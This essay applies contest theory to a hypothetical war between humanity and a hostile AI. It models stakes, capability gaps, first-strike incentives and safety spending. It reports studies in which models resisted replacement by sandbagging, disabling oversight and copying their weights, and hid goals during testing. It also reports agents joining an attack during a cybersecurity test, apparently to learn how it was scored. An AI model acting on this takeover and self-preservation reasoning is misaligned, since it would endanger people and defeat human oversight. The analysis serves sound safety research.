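A good peaceful outcome lowers the AI's stake only if the AI would still get it after losing, as in the second row. If attacking permanently forfeits that outcome, the AI has just as much at stake once the fight begins, but less reason to start it. If losing is worth 0 and winning 100, an AI with an even chance in the raffle nets 25 on average by fighting, so it is better off keeping any peace worth more than 25. An AI with a 91% chance would need a peace worth more than 83. A more capable AI therefore needs a better peaceful outcome to make attacking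 not worthwhile.

The AI side may also consist of many systems. Suppose ten systems with different goals would share the prize of 100 in the third row equally. Each has a stake of 10 and supplies its own effort, so together they exert only as much effort as a single system with a stake of 10. If each unit of their effort counts for ten of humanity's, humanity's chance rises from 50% to 91%. This wouldn't apply to copies of one system. Salib and Goldstein point out that copies that share a goal and can coordinate are best treated as a single decision-maker, which would have the full stake of 100.

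### Does almost any goal create a large stake?

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2014 made versions of a well-known argument, which implies that the last two rows of the table are the normal case. A system can't achieve its goal, whatever it is, after being shut down or given a different one, and it can usually achieve more with additional money, computing power or influence. A system that plans well therefore has reasons to protect itself, keep its goal and gather resources, even if nobody trained it to value these things. This is called instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate steps.

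The argument shows that the AI has a reason to avoid shutdown, but not that the reason is strong. A system whose only goal is to finish today's accounts has a reason to keep running until this evening, but that stake might be worth only a few units of effort. The stake would be large only if the system's goal extended far beyond the present task and could never be completed, and if no competing aim, such as following instructions, outweighed the reason to resist. These conditions depend on how developers train a particular system, and they don't follow from instrumental convergence.

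Salib and Goldstein give reasons to expect such goals anyway. AI companies want systems that can carry out long, complex plans, because those systems could replace expensive human labour. Training also doesn't reliably produce the goal that developers intended. In one famous case, developers wanted a system to finish the race in a boat-racing video game, but rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. It learned a goal with no end point instead, and circled in a lagoon hitting the same targets again and again without finishing the race.

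A hostile AI could plausibly have a large stake in the outcome, but it wouldn't necessarily have one by default. A company can profit from an AI that completes a year-long project even if the AI doesn't care what happens afterward. Fighting also puts the AI's goal at risk, so the same reasoning that favours self-preservation can favour avoiding a fight.

### Cheap effort

Even an AI that cares little about winning can have a large V, because V measures the value of winning relative to the contestant's own cost of effort. Cutting the AI's cost of effort to a tenth raises its V as much as a tenfold increase in the value it places on winning.

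Effort could require very little sacrifice from an AI. Salib and Goldstein note that even an AI less intelligent than a person could copy itself instantly and work around the clock. Suppose an AI can run a hundred copies, each as capable as one human worker, for the same sacrifice that humanity makes to commit one worker. If a unit of effort is one worker, the AI's ability ratio is 1, but its stake is a hundred times as large as it would be if each of its workers required as much sacrifice as one of ours. If a unit is instead the sacrifice humanity makes to commit one worker, the ratio is 100 and the stake is unchanged. Humanity's odds are the same either way, as long as the advantage is counted only once.

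Salib and Goldstein also observe, elsewhere in their argument, that a very capable AI gives up a lot whenever it diverts computing power from the task it values most. An AI with plenty of other valuable work would therefore have a smaller V than its running costs alone suggest. An AI that expects deletion has no such future work to protect, unless it could finish some of it before then.

### Why each side might attack first

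Salib and Goldstein use a simple game to show how humans and AIs could end up in a fight that leaves both worse off. The game has two players, "humans" and "AIs", each treated as a single decision-maker that can attack or ignore the other. Attacks by humans include shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. Attacks by AIs include any strategy that might stop humans from pursuing their own goals.

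| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | Humans 1,000, AIs 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AIs 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of 0 against an aggressive one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. The result depends on a first strike giving a large advantage, and on the winner being able to use resources that the loser would otherwise have consumed.

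The AI's fear comes from ordinary commercial incentives. The company that owns an AI can legally delete or alter it, and has good reason to if the AI's goals only partly match the company's. A replacement whose goals overlap 80% with the company's is worth much more to the company than an AI with a 40% overlap. An AI capable of strategic reasoning can foresee this. Threatening to punish it for resisting adds little deterrence, because it already expects to be turned off.

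Police, courts and governments would probably help the company regain control, so disabling the company would not be enough for the AI. Humans therefore have reason to fear the AI in turn. Salib and Goldstein argue that each side would aim to remove the other permanently, since an opponent that survived could regroup and strike back. A company would get most of the benefit of shutting down its AI, but people everywhere would share the danger of retaliation.

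The two sides' equal payoffs in this game aren't evidence that v is 1, because Salib and Goldstein chose round numbers to illustrate an order of preference and say that the exact values don't matter. They acknowledge that the order could also be different, with each side preferring peace as long as it expects the other to keep it. They also limit their argument to moderately powerful AIs, which humans can't reliably control but which can't be sure of defeating humans.

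If both sides do expect to be destroyed if they lose, this affects the underdog's effort much more than the favourite's. A side that loses would have no further use for the resources it saved, so it sacrifices something by spending them only if it wins. At given odds, a side with a 10% chance of winning therefore has reason to spend up to about ten times as much as the standard model predicts, while a side with a 90% chance has reason to spend only up to about a ninth more.

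Suppose that surviving with nothing spent is worth 1,000 to humanity and 100 to an AI a hundred times as able. In the standard raffle, with those figures as the stakes, humanity spends 83 and wins 9% of the time. If losing destroys the loser, humanity spends about 440, the AI spends 17 instead of 8, and humanity's chance rises to 21%. This assumes that humanity has 440 to spend. Its chance would still be about 21% if only humanity faced destruction. The threat of deletion therefore makes the AI more dangerous mainly by increasing the gap between winning and losing, because it does little to change how a likely winner weighs its spending.

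### How rights and trade could change the stakes

One remedy is to give AIs a legal right not to be deleted. In Salib and Goldstein's version, humans can still make the AI work mostly for them, but the law limits how badly they can treat it. If obedience gives the AI 1,500 and humans 3,500, the AI does better than the 1,000 it would get from war, and humans do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

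This arrangement is fragile. If a successful first strike were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have at most 3,999 to share with an obedient AI. They would need to give it more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000, which adds up to more than they have. The AI may also doubt that humans would keep respecting a right that costs them money. If the AI is growing stronger, humans have a further reason to attack while they still can.

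Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might design a vaccine, for example, in return for computing power to use as it liked. A contract not to exterminate each other would be worthless, because there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small trades, and those trades would make peace more valuable to both sides.

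In their example, each round of trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 rounds, trade has brought each side 5,001, slightly more than a successful first strike would. Peace is then a stable outcome, but so is war, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. If trade is worth 5,001, a side would attack if it thought there was even a 0.1% chance that the other was about to. If trade were worth 10,000, it would attack only if it thought that chance was at least 83%.

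They ignore discounting, which gives later gains less weight than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just require more rounds. But more rounds aren't always enough. If each round is worth 0.1% less than the one before, all future trade is worth at most 3,000, which is less than a first strike, however long the trade lasts. A 0.1% chance that trade ends after any round has the same effect. For trade to be worth 5,000, the rate has to be below 0.06% per round. With one round a day, the value of trade could decline by about 20% a year, which doesn't seem especially demanding, but that decline has to include the risk that AIs stop needing anything from humans.

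Trade mainly gives both sides more to lose by starting a fight. It can also lower the AI's stake in the fight, since an AI that destroys its trading partners gains less by winning. Property could lower the stake in smaller disputes, because a court can fine an AI that owns something instead of ordering its deletion. Salib and Goldstein also mention a harsher possibility, a system that would destroy resources the AI wants if the AI took over. That would make victory less valuable to the AI, but it wouldn't deter one that wanted only to avoid being shut down.

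A more able AI could demand better terms. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. War is worth 40% of the total to each side, so both prefer any division that gives them more than that. If the AI had a 90% chance of winning, the same war would be worth 72% to the AI and 8% to humanity. A peaceful division would still be possible, but humanity's share would have to be between 8% and 28%.

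If an AI could win a war with almost no losses or risk and had no use for human work, neither the losses from war nor the gains from trade would be a reason for it to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point. Even if AIs were better than people at every task, they might still gain by leaving less valuable work to people. Salib and Goldstein concede that this gain could disappear long before AIs became that powerful if AIs ran short of something people need to live, such as energy.

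### When victory brings lasting power

Winning may be worth much more than the immediate prize if it also makes the next fight easier to win. Halvor Mehlum and Karl Ove Moene, in *Fighting Against the Odds* (2006), study struggles for political power in which the winner may gain control of the army and police. They find that fighting can intensify as the sides become less equal, the opposite of the usual discouragement effect.

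They compare this with the children's game "king of the hill", in a follow-up paper, *Unequal power and the dynamics of rivalry* (2016). The child on top can push the challenger down with little effort. A higher hill discourages the challenger, because the climb is harder, but it also makes the top more worth having. What each side fights for is

the immediate prize + the discounted difference between starting the next round as the holder and starting it as the challenger

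Mehlum and Moene model the holder's advantage as less burdensome effort, which is equivalent to greater ability here. The table uses their equations for a raffle between two otherwise equal sides. Each round has an immediate prize of 100, and the next round counts for 90% as much as the present one.

| Holder's ability advantage | Each side spends in a single contest | Each side spends per round when contests repeat | Challenger's chance in each round |
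|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 2 | 22 | 32 | 33% |
| 4 | 16 | 35 | 20% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 31 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 8.3 | 1% |

Spending peaks when the holder is about 4.4 times as able as the challenger, and it doesn't fall below the level of an even contest until the holder is 19 times as able. At still larger gaps, the challenger nearly gives up. Both sides fight harder than in a single contest, but the challenger's chance in each round is the same, because the future advantage raises both stakes equally and so leaves v at 1.

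Humans hold the stronger position at present because they own the computers and make the laws. A more capable AI might hold that position more securely than humans do. Mehlum and Moene find that fighting can be most wasteful when both the positions and the groups are unequal, for example when a strong ruler faces an even stronger would-be ruler.

Their losers can fight again, but a destroyed humanity or a deleted AI could not. This can lower humanity's relative stake if only the AI's victory would be permanent. Suppose each side values one period of control at 100 and discounts later periods as before, so that permanent control is worth 1,000. If either side's victory would be permanent, v is 1, and humanity wins 9% of the time against an AI ten times as able. But if a victorious humanity would face another AI as able as the first in the next period, its victory is worth only a little over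 100, because it would probably lose the next fight. The AI's stake is still 1,000, so v falls to about 0.1 and humanity's chance in the first fight falls to 1%.

Humanity has more reason to fight a hostile AI if it can prevent others from emerging after it wins. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people who survived such a conflict might wisely stop building dangerous systems. If rivalry between companies or countries made that impossible, winning would be worth less from the start.

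### What present AI systems can tell us

Salib and Goldstein cite two studies from 2024 as evidence that AI systems already resist replacement. Experimenters told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. The models' responses included making small deliberate mistakes, trying to disable oversight, and trying to copy what they took to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outside servers.

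This is evidence that a model can recognise replacement as an obstacle to a goal and sometimes act to prevent it, but it doesn't show how large the model's stake was. In one of the studies, the behaviour served objectives that the models had been given for the test, so it needn't reflect a lasting goal of their own. To measure a stake, experimenters would have to make resistance require a sacrifice and find out how much of its goal a model would give up to avoid replacement. A model that resists only when it has to sacrifice nothing has a very small stake.

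Large numbers of AI agents can also put effort into something that has nothing to do with survival. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, about an attack that OpenAI's agents made on the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test that July. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Its account does not measure how much effort the agents would have made to avoid deletion.

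Future systems may have different goals from present ones, because developers will train them differently and give them longer tasks. Peaceful behaviour in tests would also be hard to interpret. The other 2024 study found that, during testing, a model may hide goals its developers don't want. If a future system accepted shutdown in every test, it might have little at stake, or it might have recognised that it was being tested.

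## Would humanity's effort match its stake?

Humanity would probably put in far less effort than its combined stake justifies, unless governments made people contribute. The models so far treat each side as a single player that knows what it stands to lose. But humanity is billions of people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, and some of them expect to profit from it.

### Why a group holds back

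Survival is what economists call a public good. If humanity survives an attack, everyone benefits, including people who did nothing to help. Each person bears the full burden of their own effort but gets only a tiny part of the benefit it brings, so each has a reason to free-ride by leaving the work to others.

Lee and Song's *Optimal Group Contest* traces the theory of contests between groups to Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg, who studied groups of identical members in 1990. Baik extended the theory in 1993 and 2008 to groups whose members value victory differently, and found that only the members who value it most make any effort.

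To see why, suppose one member has a stake of 50, the others have stakes of 10, and each unit of effort uses up 1 from whoever supplies it. The first member adds effort until one more unit would bring it a benefit of exactly 1. That unit would bring each of the others a benefit of only 0.2, less than the 1 they would use up, so they contribute nothing.

Now suppose 100 people with a stake of 10 each face a rival that is ten times as able and has a stake of 100. Their combined stake is 1,000. If they acted as one player, they would spend 250 and win half the time. If they decide separately, each weighs effort against a stake of only 10, and the whole group spends what one such person would spend alone, about 0.1, which gives them a 1% chance of winning. Another thousand people with the same stake would multiply the combined stake by eleven without changing the group's effort or its odds.

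The result is so extreme because every unit of effort is equally burdensome. If later units are more burdensome than earlier ones, everyone contributes something. When each person's burden grows with the square of their effort, 100 people acting separately put in a tenth of the effort they would put in acting together at the same odds, instead of a hundredth. By the same formula, eight billion people would put in about one ninety-thousandth.

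Free-riding can also weaken as a group grows. *Contests with Endogenously Valued Prizes* finds conditions under which a larger group spends more on lobbying, because what people will pay for a public good depends on how much they have left for themselves. People are also less selfish than in the model. In the attacker–defender experiments, groups of three contributed far more than purely self-interested people would, although three people can watch and influence one another in a way that billions can't.

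A single AI, or many copies of one with the same goal, would not have this problem.

### What governments can and can't fix

Governments exist partly to deal with free-riding. In the example, a tax of 2.5 on each of the 100 people would raise the 250 needed for an even chance. Each person would then gain 2.5 on average, compared with about 0.1 without the tax, so even entirely selfish people should vote for it. Governments can also conscript people, or ban a company from building a system that endangers everyone else.

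But there are many governments, and they can free-ride on each other. The next table divides the same 100 people in different ways. In each row, only the decision-maker with the largest stake determines how much the group spends.

| Who decides | Largest single stake | Group spends | Group's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person separately | 10 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Ten equal countries | 100 | 8.3 | 9% |
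| One country with half the people, and several small ones | 500 | 111 | 33% |
| One government for everyone | 1,000 | 250 | 50% |

National governments greatly improve the odds, and a very large country improves them further. But the large country in the third row contributes the whole 111 and gains only 56 on average, while the small countries together gain 167 and contribute nothing. The large country would want the others to contribute too, but they have little reason to agree.

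The example also assumes that everyone in the group wants it to win. *Contests between Two Groups for a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (Baik, 2023) considers groups in which some members would be worse off if their own side won and may therefore work against it. In each group, the only members who might make any effort are the one with the most to gain from victory and the one with the least to gain, or the most to lose. Hardly anyone wants a hostile AI to win, but before any open conflict, some people would lose money or power if others took precautions, and so have reason to resist those precautions.

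### A stake that people don't recognise

A stake affects effort only if people know about it. Suppose a government with a stake of 1,000 thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI is hostile, and has to prepare before it finds out. It will act as though its stake were 100. If the AI is hostile, is ten times as able as the government, and has a stake of 100 itself, the government's effort will be 8.3 and it will win 9% of the time. Had it known the AI was hostile, its effort would have been 250 and it would have won half the time.

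Many people now tell pollsters that they recognise the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (2026) quotes polling by David Shor in which 64% of American voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yet AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues by importance to voters, about level with crime. People who really expected to die would presumably rank it higher, so many of the 64% may have meant that the threat was possible but remote.

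Opinion can change quickly. Shor found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. By then the public had seen a series of alarming incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026) reports that between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that one of its AI systems had broken into outside organisations. Humanity can't count on such warnings, though, since a hostile AI might hide its aims.

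A side can also misjudge its chances, even if it knows what it stands to lose. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024), in *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests*, study contestants who overestimate their own ability, which in their model is equivalent to underestimating the rival's. Greater confidence makes a contestant try harder while it thinks it is behind, because it expects its effort to achieve more, but makes it try less once it thinks it is ahead.

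The table applies their equations to a raffle in which both sides have a stake of 100 and the rival is ten times as able. The rival knows the true abilities and knows about the weaker side's mistake.

| How many times too high the weaker side rates its own ability | Effort | Chance of winning it expects | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no mistake) | 8.3 | 9% | 9% |
| 4 | 24 | 43% | 16% |
| 100 | 8.3 | 91% | 9% |
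| 1,000 | 2.0 | 98% | 4.5% |

Moderate overconfidence can therefore keep an underdog fighting and improve its odds, though in the second row it spends more than its chance of winning is worth. Extreme overconfidence makes it complacent. If the weaker side's stake were 1,000, making the contest actually even, any overconfidence would reduce its effort. Rating its ability at four times its true level would cut its spending from 250 to 186 and its chance of winning from 50% to 43%.

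The kind of mistake also matters. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris contrast their result, which concerns contestants who overestimate their own ability, with earlier work by Ludwig and colleagues, who found that a contestant who underestimates the cost of effort always tries harder than an otherwise equal rival.

### How much would survival be worth paying for?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates how much people should be willing to spend on reducing the danger from AI. He starts from the value of about $10 million per life that US government agencies use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person of about $85,000.

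People should not necessarily spend $100,000 each, because the money might not remove the danger. In Jones's main case, there is a 1% risk that AI kills everyone, and it arises once, in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk. A whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and each further sum would achieve less. Giving no weight to future generations, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

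The next table shows how the answer changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

| Change to the main case | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
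| People also care about one future generation as large as the present one | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, in which the risk ranged from 0% to 2%. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations, but in 33% the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. His range for the risk is low compared with a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

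Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid even a risk of around 1%, which is at the bottom of the range of experts' estimates. Their figure is the value of complete safety, whereas Jones's figures allow for the possibility that spending only reduces the risk.

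Jones uses Covid-19 to show that such sums aren't absurd. The United States lost about 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He accepts that the comparison is limited, because the pandemic was short and 4% may not have been the right amount. Covid-19 is also a poor guide to free-riding. People who stayed at home protected themselves as well as others, so they had a selfish reason to do it, and they could see that the disease was already killing people.

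Jones's model leaves out free-riding because one decision-maker chooses for everyone. If 340 million Americans followed his main recommendation, each would pay about $134,000 over ten years, and each payment would lower the risk by roughly one chance in a hundred billion. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about a hundredth of a cent to the person who pays, so the spending is pointless for anyone acting alone even though it is worthwhile for the country. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax the chips that AI runs on and use the money for safety research.

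His model also has no opponent. Spending reduces a fixed risk, like that of an asteroid strike, whereas a hostile AI could respond to humanity's precautions. His estimates therefore apply better to spending on prevention, before any such AI exists, than to spending during a conflict.

### What people actually spend

Nobody publishes a reliable total for spending on AI safety. The best estimate comes from *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page that puts worldwide spending in 2025 at between $700 million and $1.25 billion. It attributes more than half of this to the leading AI companies and most of the rest to charitable funders and governments. The estimate is rough because some of the work it counts as safety, such as training models on people's feedback, also makes them better products, and because it could count grants to universities twice.

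Even a large error would hardly change the comparison. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion, more than 200 times the upper estimate for the whole world. Anthropic alone raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Spending is growing from a very low level. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. Charitable giving has accelerated. Longview, which directs donors' money to such work, moved over $60 million in 2025. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that the total on Longview's website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026.

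Companies also decide how much of their computing power to use for safety. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in a single week in July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). For comparison, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to controlling superintelligent AI, and a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use.

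Gan's own model suggests that moving more computing power to safety could be well worth the sacrifice. He considers a company that uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, in a scenario where full-speed development has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe. If customers gave up about two months' worth of normal use, and the company put the freed computing power into safety research early, the chance would fall to 14%. These figures depend on judgments about how dangerous AI is and how quickly safety research progresses, and nobody has measured either.

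We would expect a gap between Jones's figures and actual spending if people were free-riding or didn't recognise the danger, but the gap doesn't prove either. Some people may have considered the risk and judged it to be far below 1%, and at 0.1% the optimal spending in Jones's own model is zero. There may also be too few trained researchers to use much more money well. And totals for safety spending leave out what companies lose when they slow down, although Jones counts lost output of this kind in his figure for Covid-19.

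### The response in 2026

Two leading AI companies gave something up in 2026. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. In a second part on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic would begin training its next model in January instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems. Gangwar (2026) adds in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones.

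KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September after its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), published the same day as Amodei's second essay, proposed shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

These decisions are the best evidence of mobilisation, because both companies held back models that could have helped them get ahead. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, so the company wasn't simply repairing damage. Still, a company with a reputation for safety may gain customers and political influence by being careful, so the delay could be a smaller sacrifice than it appears.

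Anthropic's delay also shows why one company can't do much more alone. According to Mathur, leading American AI companies are often a few months apart, and American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay could therefore use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or between a ninth and a quarter of the lead over China. The company that waits bears most of that loss, while everyone shares whatever safety the delay brings.

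Amodei rejects a complete stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This stake concerns which people control AI, and it competes with the stake all humans share in keeping control at all. He may be right that both dangers are real, but a government that fears defeat by another country almost as much as defeat by an AI has little reason to slow down on its own. OpenAI similarly observes in its essay that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

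The accord that President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed at the White House in September shows much less mobilisation. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that it encourages companies to monitor their models during training with internal controls, and to have an outside auditor and an independent committee check that the controls work. The agreement is 308 words long and voluntary. In the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026), David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, calls it "no substitute for hard law". The accord recognises that there is a problem, and outside auditors could be useful, but a company that ignored it would face no penalty.

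Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax" and opposes regulation because he thinks it would put the United States at a disadvantage against China. If he means this, he sees a large stake in the race between countries and almost none in the danger from AI itself. At an investment event in San Francisco covered by the Los Angeles Times, company founders and investors described a more ordinary benefit of light regulation, higher profits for companies that build AI for defence and security.

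Supporters and opponents of regulation also spent against each other in the 2026 elections. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, describe a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. By October 2026 it had reported no new donations for a quarter, and groups that favour AI safety had become major funders. This spending is a kind of mobilisation, but much of each side's effort only offsets the other's.

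Greg Brockman of OpenAI, one of the fund's original backers, also signed the company's November essay in favour of shared safety standards. The two positions aren't necessarily inconsistent, since someone can want common standards and still oppose particular laws, or can change his mind. But they show that the stakes can conflict even within one company.

Amodei's proposed legislation would deal with part of the problem the way the tax did in the earlier example. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new model, and regulators could block training or release if they judged the danger unacceptable. No American company would then lose ground to another by being careful. The law would not cover Chinese companies, so the two governments would still need an agreement so that neither left the sacrifice to the other.

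## Could a higher stake offset a very large capability gap between AI and humanity?

A higher stake could offset an AI's tenfold capability advantage over humanity, and perhaps even a thousandfold advantage if the AI cared little about winning. It could hardly offset a millionfold advantage, because humanity would need to have a million times as much at stake as the AI and spend a million times as much. Nobody knows where in that range a real conflict would fall.

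### What the ability ratio would mean

In a conflict between humanity and an AI, A would be the ratio of what the AI achieves to what humanity achieves when each commits the same amount of resources, such as labour, electricity or computing power. If an AI could break into ten computer networks with the resources people need to break into one, A would be 10 for that kind of fighting. The number of chips an AI controls doesn't affect A, because the chips are part of its budget.

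*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) similarly defines an AI's capability as the amount of its goal that it achieves per unit of resources. But this measures how productive an AI is, and an AI that is excellent at designing medicines might be poor at defending a data centre.

None of the usual measures of AI progress gives the value of A. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein points out that there is no obvious way to turn the share of test questions an AI answers correctly into its chance of winning a war. An AI that scores 90% on a hacking test where people score 45% might win nearly every real contest against them, or only slightly more than half.

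We can't get A from the length of task an AI can complete either. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) defines an AI's time horizon as the amount of continuous human work it can replace with a 50% success rate. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the tests contain only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the choice of tasks often makes the result uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Even an exact time horizon wouldn't measure the resources the AI used or how well it would do against an opponent trying to stop it.

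Nobody has produced an accepted estimate of A, though simulated wars could in principle provide one. When both sides of a raffle put in equal effort, the stronger side's odds equal A, so an AI that won ten simulated wars for every one it lost would have an A of 10. Goldstein recommends war games involving AI, mainly to help the two sides agree about their chances. But measuring an A of 1,000 would take thousands of games, and an AI might fight differently in a real war.

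A single number may also be too simple a measure of the capability gap. An AI might be a thousand times as effective as people at attacking computers but worse at guarding a power station. Goldstein notes that biological and chemical weapons may not harm an AI, and that AI systems often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. There has never been a war between AI and humanity to learn from.

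### Humanity's chances at different gaps

The table shows humanity's chance of winning in a raffle where its odds are v to A, assuming that humanity acts as a single player and neither side runs out of resources. It is only illustrative, because nobody knows A, and v depends on what the AI wants.

| Ability ratio (A) | Equal stakes (v = 1) | Humanity has 10 times as much at stake | Humanity has 1,000 times as much at stake |
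|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 77% | 99.7% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 25% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

A higher stake helps humanity most when the capability gap is modest. Raising the stake, v, from 1 to 10 adds 52 percentage points to humanity's chance of winning when the capability gap, A, is 3, and 22 points when A is 30. When A is 1,000, it adds less than one point.

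The 50% chance in the third row also requires enormous effort from humanity. Efforts are proportional to stakes, so humanity has to put in a thousand times as much as the AI. If the AI's stake is 100, humanity's effort is 25,000 and the AI's is 25. If each side's burden grows with the square of its effort, humanity's chance drops from 50% to 3%. Humanity would do better if luck played a larger role. With r at 0.5, its chance in the bottom right-hand corner rises from 0.1% to 3%.

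Nobody seems to have published a model of a war between humans and AI in which both sides choose their effort and have different stakes. Most contest models of AI are about races between people to build it. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models such a race as an all-pay contest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a difference-form contest between two countries, and allows the harm from losing control of the AI to exceed the gain from winning the race.

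The closest work is probably Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*. They suggest treating competition between humans and AI as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. How long a side holds out depends on how much it values the prize and how much loss it will tolerate. But their simulation is about people working with chatbots on health policy and regulation, where survival is not at stake.

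### When both sides spend everything

If both sides spend everything they have, their stakes don't affect the odds, as in the earlier case of two capped budgets. In that case, if humanity has 1,000 times the AI's resources and A is 100, humanity wins 91% of the time.

Humanity would need to keep control of those resources. With A still at 100, humanity's chance of winning falls to about 50% if the AI gets 1% of all resources, and to 8% if it gets 10%. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) uses the same type of formula for combat and assumes that the winner ends up with both sides' resources. Under that assumption, an AI that won a small conflict would be better equipped for the next one.

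Humanity's stake matters until humanity reaches the limit of its resources. In the next table, the AI has one unit of resources and spends it, humanity has 1,000 units, and A is 100.

| Humanity's stake | Humanity spends | Humanity's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 216 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 900 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 (everything) | 91% |

With a stake of 200, humanity usually loses despite its far greater resources, because it considers only 41 units worth spending on the fight. A higher stake makes humanity spend more, but only up to a stake of about 12,000, when it is already spending everything it has.

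### How long would a higher stake last?

If AI systems keep improving, A will grow while humanity's stake stays roughly the same. Suppose A starts at 1 and doubles every T months. Humanity's chance falls to 50% when A reaches v, which takes

T × log₂(v) months

The logarithm is the number of doublings from 1 to v. A thousandfold stake advantage lasts about ten doublings, or about 40 months if T is four months. Four months is an assumption, also used in the next table, because nobody has measured how fast A grows.

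| Months after A was 1 | A | Humanity's chance if v = 10 | Humanity's chance if v = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 12 | 8 | 56% | 99% |
| 24 | 64 | 14% | 94% |
| 40 | 1,024 | 1% | 49% |
| 60 | 32,768 | 0.03% | 3% |

Multiplying humanity's stake by ten gives it only another 13 months. Slowing AI progress is more effective. If the doubling time T were 8 months instead of 4, a thousandfold advantage in stake would last 80 months, which is how long a millionfold advantage lasts at the faster pace.

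Progress may not be steady, either. Goldstein describes three ways AI systems could become more powerful: companies can train them with more data and computing power, new abilities can emerge suddenly, and AI systems can help improve their successors. If A jumped from 10 to 10,000, humanity's chance with a thousandfold stake advantage would fall from 99% to 9%, and people would have no time to see the balance shifting.

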